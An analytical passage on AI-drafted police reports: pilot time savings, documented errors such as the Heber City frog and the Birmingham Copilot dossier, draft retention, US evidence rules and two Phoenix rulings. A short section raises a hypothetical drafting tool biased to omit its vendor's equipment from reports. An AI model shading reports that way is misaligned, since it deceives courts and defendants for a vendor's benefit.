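None of this shows how much time a tool saves, because that requires knowing how long the same officers would have taken to write the same reports without it. The comparison is harder when officers choose whether to use the tool. Some Grover Beach officers avoided Draft One because they distrusted AI, and officers in Kent and Essex must apply for access, so the results come mainly from people who wanted to use the tool. They may work harder to make it succeed, and may overestimate the time it saved when they recall it later.

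Reported time savings also varied with writing ability. A Hertfordshire officer with dyslexia reported "huge" savings, while experienced or skilled writers reported smaller ones because they tended to spend longer checking and correcting the drafts. A pilot that attracts officers who struggle with writing will therefore overestimate the benefit to everyone else. The interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA, because the quality of a statement depends on asking the right questions. That rule would exclude new recruits, who may need the most help with writing.

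A short pilot can understate a tool's benefits because officers are still learning to use it. Hertfordshire's officers typically spent three to six months on the video team and left just as they were getting good at using ADA, so the data may understate what a settled team could achieve. But writing times can also fall because officers have stopped checking carefully, and the times alone can't distinguish this from growing skill. The Data Ethics Committee recommended that an officer who was not involved in the incident watch the video and then assess the report, which could distinguish the two.

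The committee also suggested that officers use Draft One for one month and not the next. This could easily become an experiment, though the minutes do not present it as one. If the forces randomly chose which officers started with the tool and timed every report throughout, they could compare each officer's reports with and without it. To find out how much officers corrected, the forces would also need to save the AI drafts, which they were not doing in June 2026.

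## Documented errors in deployed systems

Hertfordshire's project team kept a log of its tool's errors and let outside researchers study it. Elsewhere, the public has learned of errors mainly from news stories, public-records requests and official inquiries. These sources usually give less detail than an error log, and they sometimes contradict each other.

### The frog in Heber City

The best-known error is an AI-written police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, Sergeant Rick Keel explained in December 2025 that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background and the software had included it in the report. Keel said the department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports."

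The details are less certain than the coverage suggests. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had told the City Council a very similar story in late October, before his department began testing any such software. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that he heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. Sever said he had read the police report himself. In his version, a magic book also appeared and granted wishes, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*.

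The two accounts of a police report saying that a Utah officer turned into a frog seem more likely to describe one incident, attributed to a different department in the retelling, than two incidents within a few weeks. Sever may have misremembered what was on television, since a frog and a wish fit the Disney film better than *Harry Potter*.

It is also unclear which product generated the line. Heber City was trying Draft One on weekdays and Code Four, a rival product from a start-up, at weekends. FOX 13 News mentions Code Four right after the anecdote but doesn't attribute the line to either product. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog essay, attributes it to Draft One, citing FOX 13. There is a remote possibility that the frog was deliberate, since Draft One can insert absurd sentences to test whether officers are reading. Heber City had that setting off,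 but nobody has reported what software or settings West Jordan used.

The department kept using AI. In May 2026, Sever told KPCW that a report that once took an hour now took about ten minutes (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). FOX 13 had earlier watched Keel stage a mock traffic stop to see whether the software would produce another strange report. The draft was fairly normal but still needed corrections, and a list of them would have been more useful than the frog anecdote.

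### Names and number plates in Lafayette

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Form One, another Axon product, which fills in fields such as names and addresses but does not write the narrative. Officers using Draft One must complete those fields themselves, so a reliable version of Form One would be valuable.

Thomas Brewster of Forbes obtained Lafayette officers' emails about Form One through a public-records request and reported on them in July 2026. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* reproduces the main passages. After seven months of testing, many officers thought the tool was wasting their time. It got names and license plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. One officer wrote that a simple form he used to fill out in 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to fix so many errors.

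Axon replied that Lafayette had "early access" to the tool, implying that the finished version will be better. That may well be true, and early testing is meant to find faults, but neither Axon nor the department gave any information that would let an outsider check.

The emails are more credible than testimonials because the officers were writing to colleagues, not for publication. But they are complaints, and people seldom email each other when software works well. The three-minute figure is one officer's estimate and is no more precise than the favorable estimates from departments that liked Draft One.

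Form One's errors with names don't quite support Techdirt's argument that there is little reason to trust Draft One with a whole police stop. Names and plates are unusually hard for speech recognition because the surrounding words give so little help. When a driver at a traffic stop admits to having had "two", software can guess that the driver probably means beers, but context can't show whether a plate contains a B or a D. A narrative tool could make few errors like these and still make many of a different kind.

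A wrong plate causes more harm in a database field than in a narrative, because officers search by plate. If Form One had mistranscribed the plate of Pruitt's pickup, the records system might have linked a drink-driving arrest to someone else's truck.

### An officer who was not at the scene

In September 2024, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, told local police chiefs in a memo about an "otherwise excellent report" that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. GeekWire obtained the memo through a records request. The reviewing officer apparently missed the error, since the report reached prosecutors.

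Criminal Legal News identifies the tool as Draft One and calls the mistake a hallucination, but the model may have misinterpreted a real name in its input. Body cameras pick up radio traffic, so the absent officer's name could have come over the radio while the camera was running. Checking this would require searching the transcript for the name.

Clark's office responded by refusing AI-drafted narratives. He acknowledged that officers must edit their reports and vouch for them under penalty of perjury, but said some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review" (EFF, 2024).

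### General chatbots in police work

Three other cases involve general-purpose AI tools not designed for police records. The most consequential happened in Birmingham, England. In October 2025 the city's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees crowd safety at large events, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose dossier mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

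Members of Parliament asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the match had come from. He told them in early January 2026 that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. Days later he corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, had produced the match.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary that month on the force's advice. He found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the decision it already favoured. He also found several inaccuracies in the advice, including the invented match and errors about disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Guildford retired within days.

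Copilot supplied a false claim about a West Ham match, which any list of past fixtures would have exposed. The inspectorate's findings suggest that nobody checked because people who have settled on a conclusion have little reason to check the material that supports it. A better model might have avoided this error without making the rest of the dossier any less misleading.

In a footnote to her November 2025 opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a case about force against protesters and journalists in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis criticised an immigration agent's use of ChatGPT. Body-camera footage showed the agent giving the chatbot several images and a brief sentence about an encounter, and asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermines the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared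 with the footage.

Her "may" is important because the footnote does not trace any particular false statement to ChatGPT. It mainly documents a bad method. A report on the use of force has to explain what the person did, what the agent perceived and why the agent responded as he did. One sentence and a few pictures can't supply that, so the model has to make up whatever the agent leaves out.

In the third case, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of seized drugs on Facebook in the summer of 2025, and readers noticed garbled lettering on the packaging. The department first denied using AI, then apologised and explained that an officer had used ChatGPT to add the department's patch to the photograph. Image generators typically redraw the whole picture even when asked for one small addition, so ChatGPT had also altered the evidence shown in the photograph. The department invited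 reporters to see the real items.

The Westbrook picture was used for publicity, and the original evidence still existed. The edit would have been far more serious if the officer had filed the altered picture in place of the original.

Outsiders raised the alarm in all three cases: members of Parliament, a judge and people on Facebook. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026) warns that officers who use public AI tools without oversight expose their agencies to legal and credibility risks. Veritone, which sponsored the article, sells AI software to police and could benefit from the warning, but these cases support it.

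### Where the errors began

Journalists and lawyers tend to call all such errors hallucinations. The frog error was not one in the strict sense, because the film was in the audio. The distinction matters in practice because a better microphone might reduce mishearings but would not prevent invented details.

| Origin | What goes wrong | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Speech recognition produces the wrong word | Probably some of Lafayette's names and plates | Replay the audio, or check the plate against registration records |
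| Wrong speaker | The words are right but the draft gives them to the wrong person | The East Palo Alto draft that confused members of a family | Replay the audio, or ask the people who were there |
| Background sound | A television, radio or bystander enters the narrative | Heber City's frog | Read the draft if the result is absurd; otherwise replay the audio |
| Hallucination | The model adds something its input doesn't support | The clear weather in a Hertfordshire statement | Look for the source of every sentence |
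| Omission | A relevant fact is missing | Things Anchorage officers saw but didn't say | Compare the draft with the video and the officer's own account |
| Misuse of a general chatbot | Someone relies on the tool without adequate sources or checks | Birmingham, Chicago and Westbrook | Ask how the person made the document |

The last row overlaps with the others because it concerns how a person used the tool rather than how the tool failed. The West Ham match was also a hallucination, unless Copilot found it on an inaccurate web page.

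Audio problems account for the first three rows, and they are worse in some kinds of police work than others. The ACLU cites customers who told IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, that Axon's product did worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, in loud places, and when unrelated conversations, such as radio chatter, cut in. A pursuit or a serious crash is likely to matter in court, so the drafts may be least reliable in some of the cases where errors do the most harm.

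Some errors have no clear place in the table. One is the false claim of earlier threats in the Australian test that Fradella and White describe, where the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that." If the speech recogniser dropped the word "no", the language model repeated a transcription error. If the transcript was right, the language model reversed her meaning. The vendor would need to fix the speech recogniser in the first case and the language model in the second.

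### Errors that look right

The frog error was too obvious to lead to a criminal charge. SmarterArticles contrasts it with an invented but realistic example, in which a suspect "reached toward" his waistband and the report has him reaching "into" it. The change turns an ambiguous movement into one that suggests he was taking hold of something, which could help justify a search or a shooting.

A tool that works from audio could easily make an error like this. Suppose an officer shouts "he's reaching!" The transcript doesn't mention a waistband or include a preposition, but a full sentence in a report needs to specify where the man reached, so the model adds whatever usually follows in such reports. The officer reviewing the draft sees a grammatical sentence that roughly matches what happened. He may not remember which preposition is right, and after reading the draft he may remember the wrong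 one.

Video-analysis software such as Code Four's might settle the question if the camera had a clear view of the man's hand, but it could also misread the movement. No documented case of such a misreading has turned up so far, but few departments have used these products for long.

Fair and Just Prosecution, an organisation that works with reform-minded prosecutors, warns that even small factual mistakes can raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. Its example, reported in Davis Vanguard's *Fair and Just Prosecution Warns AI in Law Enforcement May Breach Constitution* (2025), is contraband in plain view at a traffic stop. Officers may generally seize an obviously illegal item that they can see from a place where they are entitled to be. Pruitt saw the open can in the cup holder through the window. If his draft described the can as found "during a search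 of the vehicle", the prosecutor would have to justify the search and might lose evidence that Pruitt had obtained lawfully.

Sever told the Park Record that he expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They would catch an obvious error like the frog, but are much less likely to notice a wrong preposition.

Draft One can insert absurd sentences into its drafts to check that officers read them, but this in effect trains officers to look for obvious errors rather than plausible ones. Removing the sentences also takes time. The Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah used the setting in a 90-day trial with six deputies. A sergeant there considered it essential for making deputies read their drafts, but it reduced the time saved, and the office decided not to buy Draft One.

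Defence lawyers may therefore be left to catch plausible errors. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told Park Record that it would be "unethical" for a lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value. Lawyers would have to check basic details against the footage in more and more cases, and public defenders are already overworked.

### Why the cases give no error rate

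The King County report is one confirmed case, which is enough to show that a false statement can get through officer review and reach a prosecutor, but not how often that happens.

The errors that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 AI drafts contain 5 absurd errors and 200 plausible ones, and that officers catch all of the absurd errors and half of the plausible ones. Journalists hear about one in five of the caught absurd errors, because they make good stories, and one in a hundred of the caught plausible ones. The public would then read one story of each kind, although plausible errors were 40 times as common, and none about the 100 errors that nobody caught.

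Dividing the known errors by the number of reports would give a misleadingly low error rate. Even ten known errors among the roughly 600,000 reports attributed to Draft One would be only one in 60,000. Hertfordshire's much smaller pilot produced several hallucinations, so a rate that low would mostly reflect how rarely anyone checks a draft and publishes the result.

Someone counting news stories, by contrast, could easily count the same error several times. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) and Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* both repeated FOX 13's account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes the Park Record article on the same incident, which names a different film.

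These cases also do not show that AI drafts contain more errors than reports officers write themselves. Officers mishear names and leave out details too, but news outlets rarely cover errors such as a wrong number plate in a handwritten report. SmarterArticles argues that human errors are easier to spot because a tired officer leaves gaps and writes "it appeared that", while a model's text is equally fluent whether it is right or a guess. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would require checking both kinds of report, from similar incidents, against the recordings.

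A department could estimate its own error rate by comparing a random sample of AI drafts with the footage. If about 5% of drafts contained a serious error, it would need roughly 450 drafts to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At forty minutes of video per draft, reviewers would have to watch 300 hours of footage, which a large department or a university could manage.

The department would also need the original drafts, because an EFF investigation found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a finished report the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. The drafts from Heber City's trial of Draft One were not kept either, so if that tool did write about the frog, the department may no longer be able to prove it.

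## Custody, authorship and disclosure of an AI-drafted report in court

A defence lawyer who suspects that software put a false sentence into a police report has to ask whether the recording is complete and unaltered (custody), whether the officer or the language model wrote the sentence (authorship), and which records the prosecution must hand over (disclosure). A department may be able to prove that the recording is intact but be unable to show whether the officer or the model wrote the sentence.

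Suppose Pruitt's signed report on the drink-driving stop includes these four sentences: "I observed the truck drift over the centre line. The driver stated that he had consumed two beers several hours earlier. I smelled beer at the window. During the walking test he was unable to maintain his balance."

The video's chain of custody (the record of who held it, when, and what they did to it) has no gaps. The camera uploaded the file automatically, and the evidence store logged everyone who opened it. The file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, would change if anyone altered the file, and it still matches a year later. The jury will see exactly what the camera recorded, but they can learn much less about the report from the video.

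| Sentence in the report | Where it may have come from | What the intact video can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The truck drifted over the line | Pruitt's own observation, or the caller's description repeated over the radio | What the dispatcher said; what Pruitt saw only if the camera had a view of the road |
| The driver admitted to two beers | The transcript | The driver's exact words |
| Pruitt smelled beer | Pruitt's notes or edits, or the model's guess | Nothing |
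| The driver couldn't keep his balance | Pruitt's notes or edits, or the model's guess | Whether he swayed, if his body was in the picture |

Only the caller saw the truck drift. Axon advises officers to start recording on the way to a call, so the microphone could have picked up the dispatcher repeating the caller's description, which the model then wrote up as something Pruitt saw. The stop may still have been lawful, because police can sometimes act on a caller's report, but the prosecutor would be defending it with an observation that Pruitt never made.

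### What the EFF found in 2025

In 2025, the EFF investigated authorship by using public records requests to collect reports, emails, contracts, policies and software settings from police agencies that used Draft One. It read these alongside Axon's manuals. Officers edited the draft in a browser window and copied the text into their department's records system. Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Nothing in the copied text showed which words had come from the model.

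The audit logs did not fill this gap, because they recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but none of the text. Some departments could not identify which reports had been written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, but only because its reports carried a disclosure and staff could search for the words "draft one".

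Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist. An Axon representative first told them to go through each officer's log, then exported a list of the reports from Axon's internal tracking. Axon could therefore identify the reports more easily than the department that had filed them. Axon also told Frederick about a bug that had let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards at least three times.

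The EFF, which campaigns against AI-drafted police reports, concluded that Axon had deliberately designed Draft One to avoid audits. That motive is harder to establish than the fact that the drafts are missing, but Axon acknowledged that it had chosen not to store them.

### Whether Draft One keeps drafts now

Draft One can now keep the original AI draft if the police department turns the feature on. Axon announced it for December 2025, for US agencies only, in response to new legislation, and the May 2026 guide has a chapter on it. The setting is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies and retention schedules before storing drafts. A department's administrators control the setting, so officers cannot turn it on for a single report. Most US agencies are small and have few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so many may never change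 the default.

Axon has also added a report that lists Draft One use across a department. This should solve Lafayette's problem, although the report does not show who wrote which sentence.

With retention turned on, the system saves the original draft, before the officer inserts it into the report and starts editing, but not the edited versions. Comparing the stored draft with the final report would show the overall changes, which is usually what a lawyer needs. The stored draft also excludes any absurd sentences the department has set the software to plant, because the software adds them after the model has finished. If Draft One was responsible for Heber City's frog, a stored draft could have shown whether it was a planted error.

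A department can set the system to delete each draft along with the recordings it was based on. If the department keeps video for two years and reports for ten, the draft will be missing for eight of the years in which someone might challenge a conviction. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than video not to use automatic deletion. Axon's records software also deletes the whole draft when someone redacts a narrative as part of a partial seal, unless the draft has already been downloaded.

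Axon compares drafts with finished reports for its own purposes, through a voluntary programme described in its *FAQ* (2025). A language model removes personal details and then summarises what officers changed. Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years. The summaries are not supposed to identify anyone, so they would be of little use to an individual defendant, but they could show how often officers correct a draft and what they correct. Axon does not appear to have published those figures.

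### Why Axon didn't store them

Axon's product manager for generative AI explained the original design at a roundtable that the EFF quotes: "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". If the drafts had been kept, police departments and prosecutors' offices would have had to find them and perhaps give them to the defence. Sparing them that trouble is a poor reason for the design from a defendant's point of view, since the drafts most troublesome to disclose are likely to be the ones that differ from the report in important ways.

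Security is a better reason for not storing drafts. Axon tells users it keeps work in the browser so that reports are not stored outside the department's records system. If a dispatcher reads out a conviction from an FBI database, every stored draft that includes it is another copy to protect. But the evidence store already holds the recording of the dispatcher, so a department could protect the draft the same way.

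Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, pointing out that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report he types. The EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas with Draft One, Axon's software writes the first draft and the officer then edits it. The reply is convincing. When Pruitt deletes a sentence he typed, he is revising his own account, but when he deletes one the model wrote, the deletion shows that the software got something wrong. If he leaves the model's sentence in, he may be accepting a claim he would never have made.

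An AI draft is more like rough interview notes than a word-processor draft. In *United States v. Harris* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the FBI must preserve agents' original interview notes, even though the agents had used them to write formal reports. Like those notes, an AI draft is an intermediate record that could reveal what changed before the final version.

The president of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, told KVPR (2025), a public radio station, that keeping every draft, interim and final version would burden short-staffed forces and create broad liability. The main burden is the time lawyers and records staff would spend reading and disclosing the drafts. Keeping only the first draft, as Axon's feature does, limits that work. Storage costs almost nothing, since an 800-word draft takes up about 5 kilobytes and the first drafts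 of 600,000 reports would need roughly 3 gigabytes.

### The argument for keeping the draft

Critics of drafting tools rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Police reports influence decisions about arrest, charges, detention and pleas.
2. The AI draft influences the report.
3. Without the draft, nobody can examine that influence.

Critics conclude that departments should keep the AI draft. Defenders of the current practice mainly reply that the officer adopts every word by signing the report, and that the recording survives for anyone who wants to check it.

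The first premise is the most secure, although a report can't influence an arrest that has already happened. Pruitt, for example, had arrested the driver before he wrote his report. A report can influence a later arrest on a warrant, and it informs every decision after the arrest. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whom Stanley cites, argues that the facts police write down "can change the tenor, severity, and trajectory of the criminal case". Keeping the recording doesn't weaken this premise much, because a prosecutor with many minor cases will rarely watch forty minutes of video for each one.

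There is less evidence for the second premise. Draft One does change how reports read. According to the EFF, a records supervisor in Campbell, California, warned staff that they might notice "a significant difference with the narrative format". The tool can also change the tone of what people said. In *RoboCop on Patrol*, published by the Denver paper Westword, a police spokesman in Arvada, Colorado, said that if a suspect threatened to kill an officer's whole family, Draft One would write that the suspect "was upset". That error favours the suspect, but it could also remove evidence of a crime.

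Officers do correct some of the AI's errors. In a demonstration for a Westword journalist, the tool changed a caller's surname from "Martines", which she had spelled out, to "Martinez", and her vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors, but he was working in front of a journalist. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much AI text remains after editing on an ordinary shift.

An officer who adopts an AI-drafted report is responsible for every word of it. Draft One's standard acknowledgement has the officer declare that he is "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report". But an officer can adopt a sentence he would not have written. If Pruitt would have written "stepped off the line twice" but signs a draft that says "was unable to maintain his balance", he is responsible for the stronger claim even though it came from the model.

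The third premise is true of authorship but too strong for accuracy. A lawyer can use the recording to check what the driver said without knowing who wrote the sentence about it. The recording can't confirm the smell of beer, however. Running the tool again would not reliably reproduce the original draft, because models can give different answers to the same input, vendors update them, and the notes that Pruitt typed no longer exist. Asking Pruitt which words were his is also unreliable, given how poorly people in the memory experiments remembered their own contributions.

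A stored draft would help show where some sentences came from, but not all. If "I smelled beer" appears in the final report but not in the draft, Pruitt almost certainly added it. If it appears in the draft but nobody mentioned a smell on the recording, it may have come from his unsaved notes or from the model. To trace such a sentence, the department would have to keep his notes as well as the transcript, the draft and the final report.

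The argument therefore supports keeping the officer's notes as strongly as it supports keeping drafts. It doesn't settle whether police should use the tools. Ferguson objects that writing out the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. That objection would still apply if departments stored every draft, because the officer would still have skipped the writing. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* goes further and advises defence lawyers to presume any AI-drafted narrative unreliable until they can trace each factual claim to its source. This is sensible advice for defence lawyers but would be too strict as a rule for courts, because the trials and pilots have not shown that most claims in these reports are wrong.

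### Vendors with an interest in the wording

Companies that sell AI report-drafting tools often sell other equipment that appears in police reports, and may want the reports to describe that equipment favourably or leave it out. Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) raises this possibility in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Axon sells Tasers, licence-plate readers and drones. Motorola Solutions, which also sells an AI report product, owns the licence-plate-reader company Vigilant.

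A Vigilant training slideshow for police once recommended leaving plate readers out of reports where possible. A drafting tool could omit them without anyone having to persuade officers. Suppose a plate reader had flagged Pruitt's pickup, and the AI draft began at the driver's window. The defence might never learn that a plate reader had prompted the stop, or ask how often it misreads plates.

Stanley doubts that any company does this yet, and he offers no example of an altered draft. He compares it to Volkswagen programming its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cheat on them. Vendors do have an incentive, but one caught altering police reports would endanger its whole business. A model could also leave out equipment for innocent reasons, such as nobody having mentioned it aloud.

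One stored draft would be little evidence of whether a tool is biased. An auditor would need hundreds of drafts and the matching recordings to see whether the tool omits, say, the vendor's Tasers more often than comparable details. Access to the vendor's hidden instructions would also help, though a bias from training might not appear in them.

### What a jury may hear

Juries rarely receive a police report as evidence of what happened. The report is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers as proof of what it says. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) admits many public records despite this, but in a criminal case it excludes matters that police officers observed. The prosecution therefore generally has to call Pruitt to testify. Most criminal cases are in state courts, which have their own rules, often similar to the federal ones.

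Pruitt may reread his report before he testifies or consult it on the stand to refresh his memory. If he uses it on the stand, Rule 612 entitles the defence to inspect it and question him about it. If he only reads it beforehand, the judge decides whether justice requires the same access. The rule covers the document he used, so it would not normally cover an AI draft he never reopened.

If the report doesn't revive Pruitt's memory, the prosecutor may be able to read it to the jury as a recorded recollection. Rule 803(5) allows this when the witness once knew the facts, can no longer recall them well enough to testify fully, and "made or adopted" the record while the facts were fresh in his memory. "Adopted" helps the prosecution because Pruitt need not have typed the report himself. But the record must also accurately reflect what he knew. He might be able to vouch for "two beers" but struggle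 with "unable to maintain his balance" if he remembers neither the driver's walk nor writing the sentence.

Rule 901 requires only enough evidence that an item is what the party offering it claims. Pruitt can authenticate the video by testifying that it fairly shows the stop, and he can authenticate the report by recognising it as the one he signed. Neither step establishes who wrote a given sentence in the report or whether it is true. A defence lawyer who wanted to use the AI draft would have to authenticate it too, perhaps with the system's logs.

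The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors usually can't use an absent witness's testimonial statement, such as an accusation made to police, unless the witness is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them. In a 2024 paper, Stanley argues that confrontation requires defendants to be able to examine how software generated the evidence against them. Current doctrine offers limited support for this, because the defence can question Pruitt if he testifies, and courts have generally held that a machine's own output is not the statement of a witness.

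Christian Quinn, the former deputy police chief, worries that an officer might testify that the AI wrote a passage and he merely signed it. That answer would probably damage the prosecution, but it might not violate the right to confrontation. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court found no violation when a witness had forgotten the basis for his earlier identification, because he was in court answering questions. Rule 602 separately requires witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. It would prevent Pruitt from testifying to a detail he knew only from the draft, if anyone could show that he had learned it there.

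### What the prosecution must hand over

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is important enough that it might have changed the outcome. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness's credibility and to evidence known only to the police. An AI draft could qualify if, for example, Pruitt changed "the driver completed the walking test" to "the driver failed the walking test". He may have been correcting an error, but the defence would want to ask him about the change.

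The draft would not necessarily count as Pruitt's own earlier statement. Under California's retention law it does not, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The federal Jencks Act requires prosecutors to produce written statements that their witnesses have made, signed or otherwise approved. That would cover the finished report, but probably not a draft the officer had not yet accepted. A lawyer could still ask him why he changed it.

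The constitutional duty to disclose often won't cover an AI draft before a guilty plea, and nearly all US convictions come from pleas. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence affecting a witness's credibility before a plea agreement, and an AI draft will often be that kind of evidence. State disclosure rules may require more, but where they don't, a defendant could plead guilty without seeing the draft.

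Prosecutors also can't disclose a draft that nobody kept. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the loss of evidence that might have helped the defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A department that used Draft One before the software could store drafts could fairly easily answer a claim of bad faith. Leaving the new retention setting off is a more deliberate choice, but a defendant would probably still have to show that the police knew, or had reason to think, that the draft would help him. The product manager's remark about disclosure headaches would help the defendant, though it shows Axon's motive and not necessarily the department's.

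Green (2025), in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a guide for the prosecutors' network Fair and Just Prosecution, expects defendants to request more than the draft, including the tool's accuracy record, algorithms and training data. Vendors treat much of this as proprietary, and police and prosecutors may not have it. It is uncertain whether *Brady* covers information that only the vendor holds. Most defendants would find the tool's error rate more useful than its algorithms.

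A retained draft can also protect the officer. Green reproduces a warning from prosecutors in King County, Washington, that an AI error in a signed report could leave an officer unable to prove "an error of oversight, and not an intentional falsehood". Prosecutors may then have to disclose the mistake in every later case in which he testifies. If the false sentence was already in the AI draft, the draft would be evidence that he overlooked it rather than made it up, although he would still have signed an untrue report.

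Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a judge can strike a false statement from an officer's warrant affidavit if the officer made it knowingly or recklessly, and then decide whether the rest still establishes probable cause. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2025) described a murder case in which the trial court found that a detective had recklessly included one false statement and left out a relevant fact. The court removed the statement, added the fact and still found probable cause. With an AI-drafted affidavit, the judge would also have to decide whether an officer who signed a false sentence without checking it was reckless or merely negligent. A stored draft would show where the sentence came from, but not how carefully the officer had read it.

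### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has proposed a rule for machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, but it is not in force and would rarely apply to police reports. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The remaining steps include Supreme Court approval and a waiting period in Congress, so on the normal timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

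Proposed Rule 707 covers machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The judge would have to find that the output was based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Pruitt's account of a smell and a walking test is mostly ordinary testimony about what he saw and did, so the rule would not cover it, whether he or software drafted it. The rule would be more relevant if a prosecutor offered software's conclusion that a blurred object in the footage was a gun.

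The rule would also have no effect at the stages where reports matter most. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to arrest warrants, preliminary hearings, bail decisions or sentencing, so a judge can find probable cause from a report that a jury would never see.

### Two rulings in Phoenix

Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona, issued the first two prominent court rulings on AI-drafted police reports in November 2026, at one of those early stages. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the question yet.

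In the first case, a state trooper arrested a man on 29 October for driving at about 100 miles per hour on Interstate 10 while drunk. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) lists the evidence in the trooper's statement: the smell of alcohol, several open containers and "six out of six" signs of intoxication on the roadside tests. The statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo's AI had helped generate it. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) quotes the disclosure as adding that all facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

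Fenzel found that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not determine probable cause. He released the man, who then missed a court date on 12 November. ABC News reports that the order left prosecutors free to continue. Focal News' *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) calls this a dismissal but also notes that the man still faced the charges.

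Sean Harrington, who directs a legal technology lab at Arizona State University's law school, told Focal News that the reasoning "didn't really seem to hold water". He pointed out that no rule stops officers from using AI to draft a probable cause statement, and that they remain responsible for the facts in it. Raul Garcia, who represents the state police, likewise told ABC News that under department policy the trooper is the author and must check the draft against the footage.

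Harrington has the stronger argument under the ordinary test for probable cause. If the trooper observed what is in the report he signed, the facts were easily sufficient, and judges routinely rely on written statements at this stage. But the Arizona Court of Appeals (2003) has quoted the Supreme Court's requirement of a "fair and reliable determination of probable cause" before any significant restraint on liberty. Fenzel had a document that disclosed AI help but did not identify which parts the AI had written. A short statement from the trooper in his own words, or the relevant minutes of video, might have resolved Fenzel's doubts.

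The ruling also gives officers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. If the trooper had left out the disclosure, Fenzel would likely have found probable cause. Blinded reviewers of the Manchester reports could not tell which ones involved Draft One. A court that wants honest disclosures should respond to them by asking for more information, rather than releasing the suspect at once.

Fenzel's second ruling was more measured. Police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives said she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer disclosed using Draft One and reviewing and editing the report. According to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance as Courts Scrutinize Police* (2026), Fenzel rejected the felony assault charge because the narrative described no specific threats and no movement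 towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but wrote that the weight of the evidence was "limited" because he had so little information about how much the AI had contributed.

The felony charge thus failed because of the facts in the report, not because of AI. But it still matters who wrote that the woman did not move towards the alleged victim. This may have been the officer's observation, which helped her, or the model may have added it because nobody on the recording mentioned any movement, in which case the charge may have failed because of a guess.

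Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had emailed police about AI disclosures. Focal News links the email to both rulings, but it was dated 10 November, two days before the Gilbert arrest, so only the first could have prompted it. The email's suggested disclosure describes AI as "solely an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and attributes every fact to the officer's own investigation.

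That wording might be accurate if an officer dictated an account and software tidied it, but it would be hard to defend if a tool selected facts from a recording and wrote the first draft. It is also a longer version of the assurance that had already failed to satisfy Fenzel in the first case. If the AI draft were stored, a court could check that assurance against it.

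## Live use in emergency call centres

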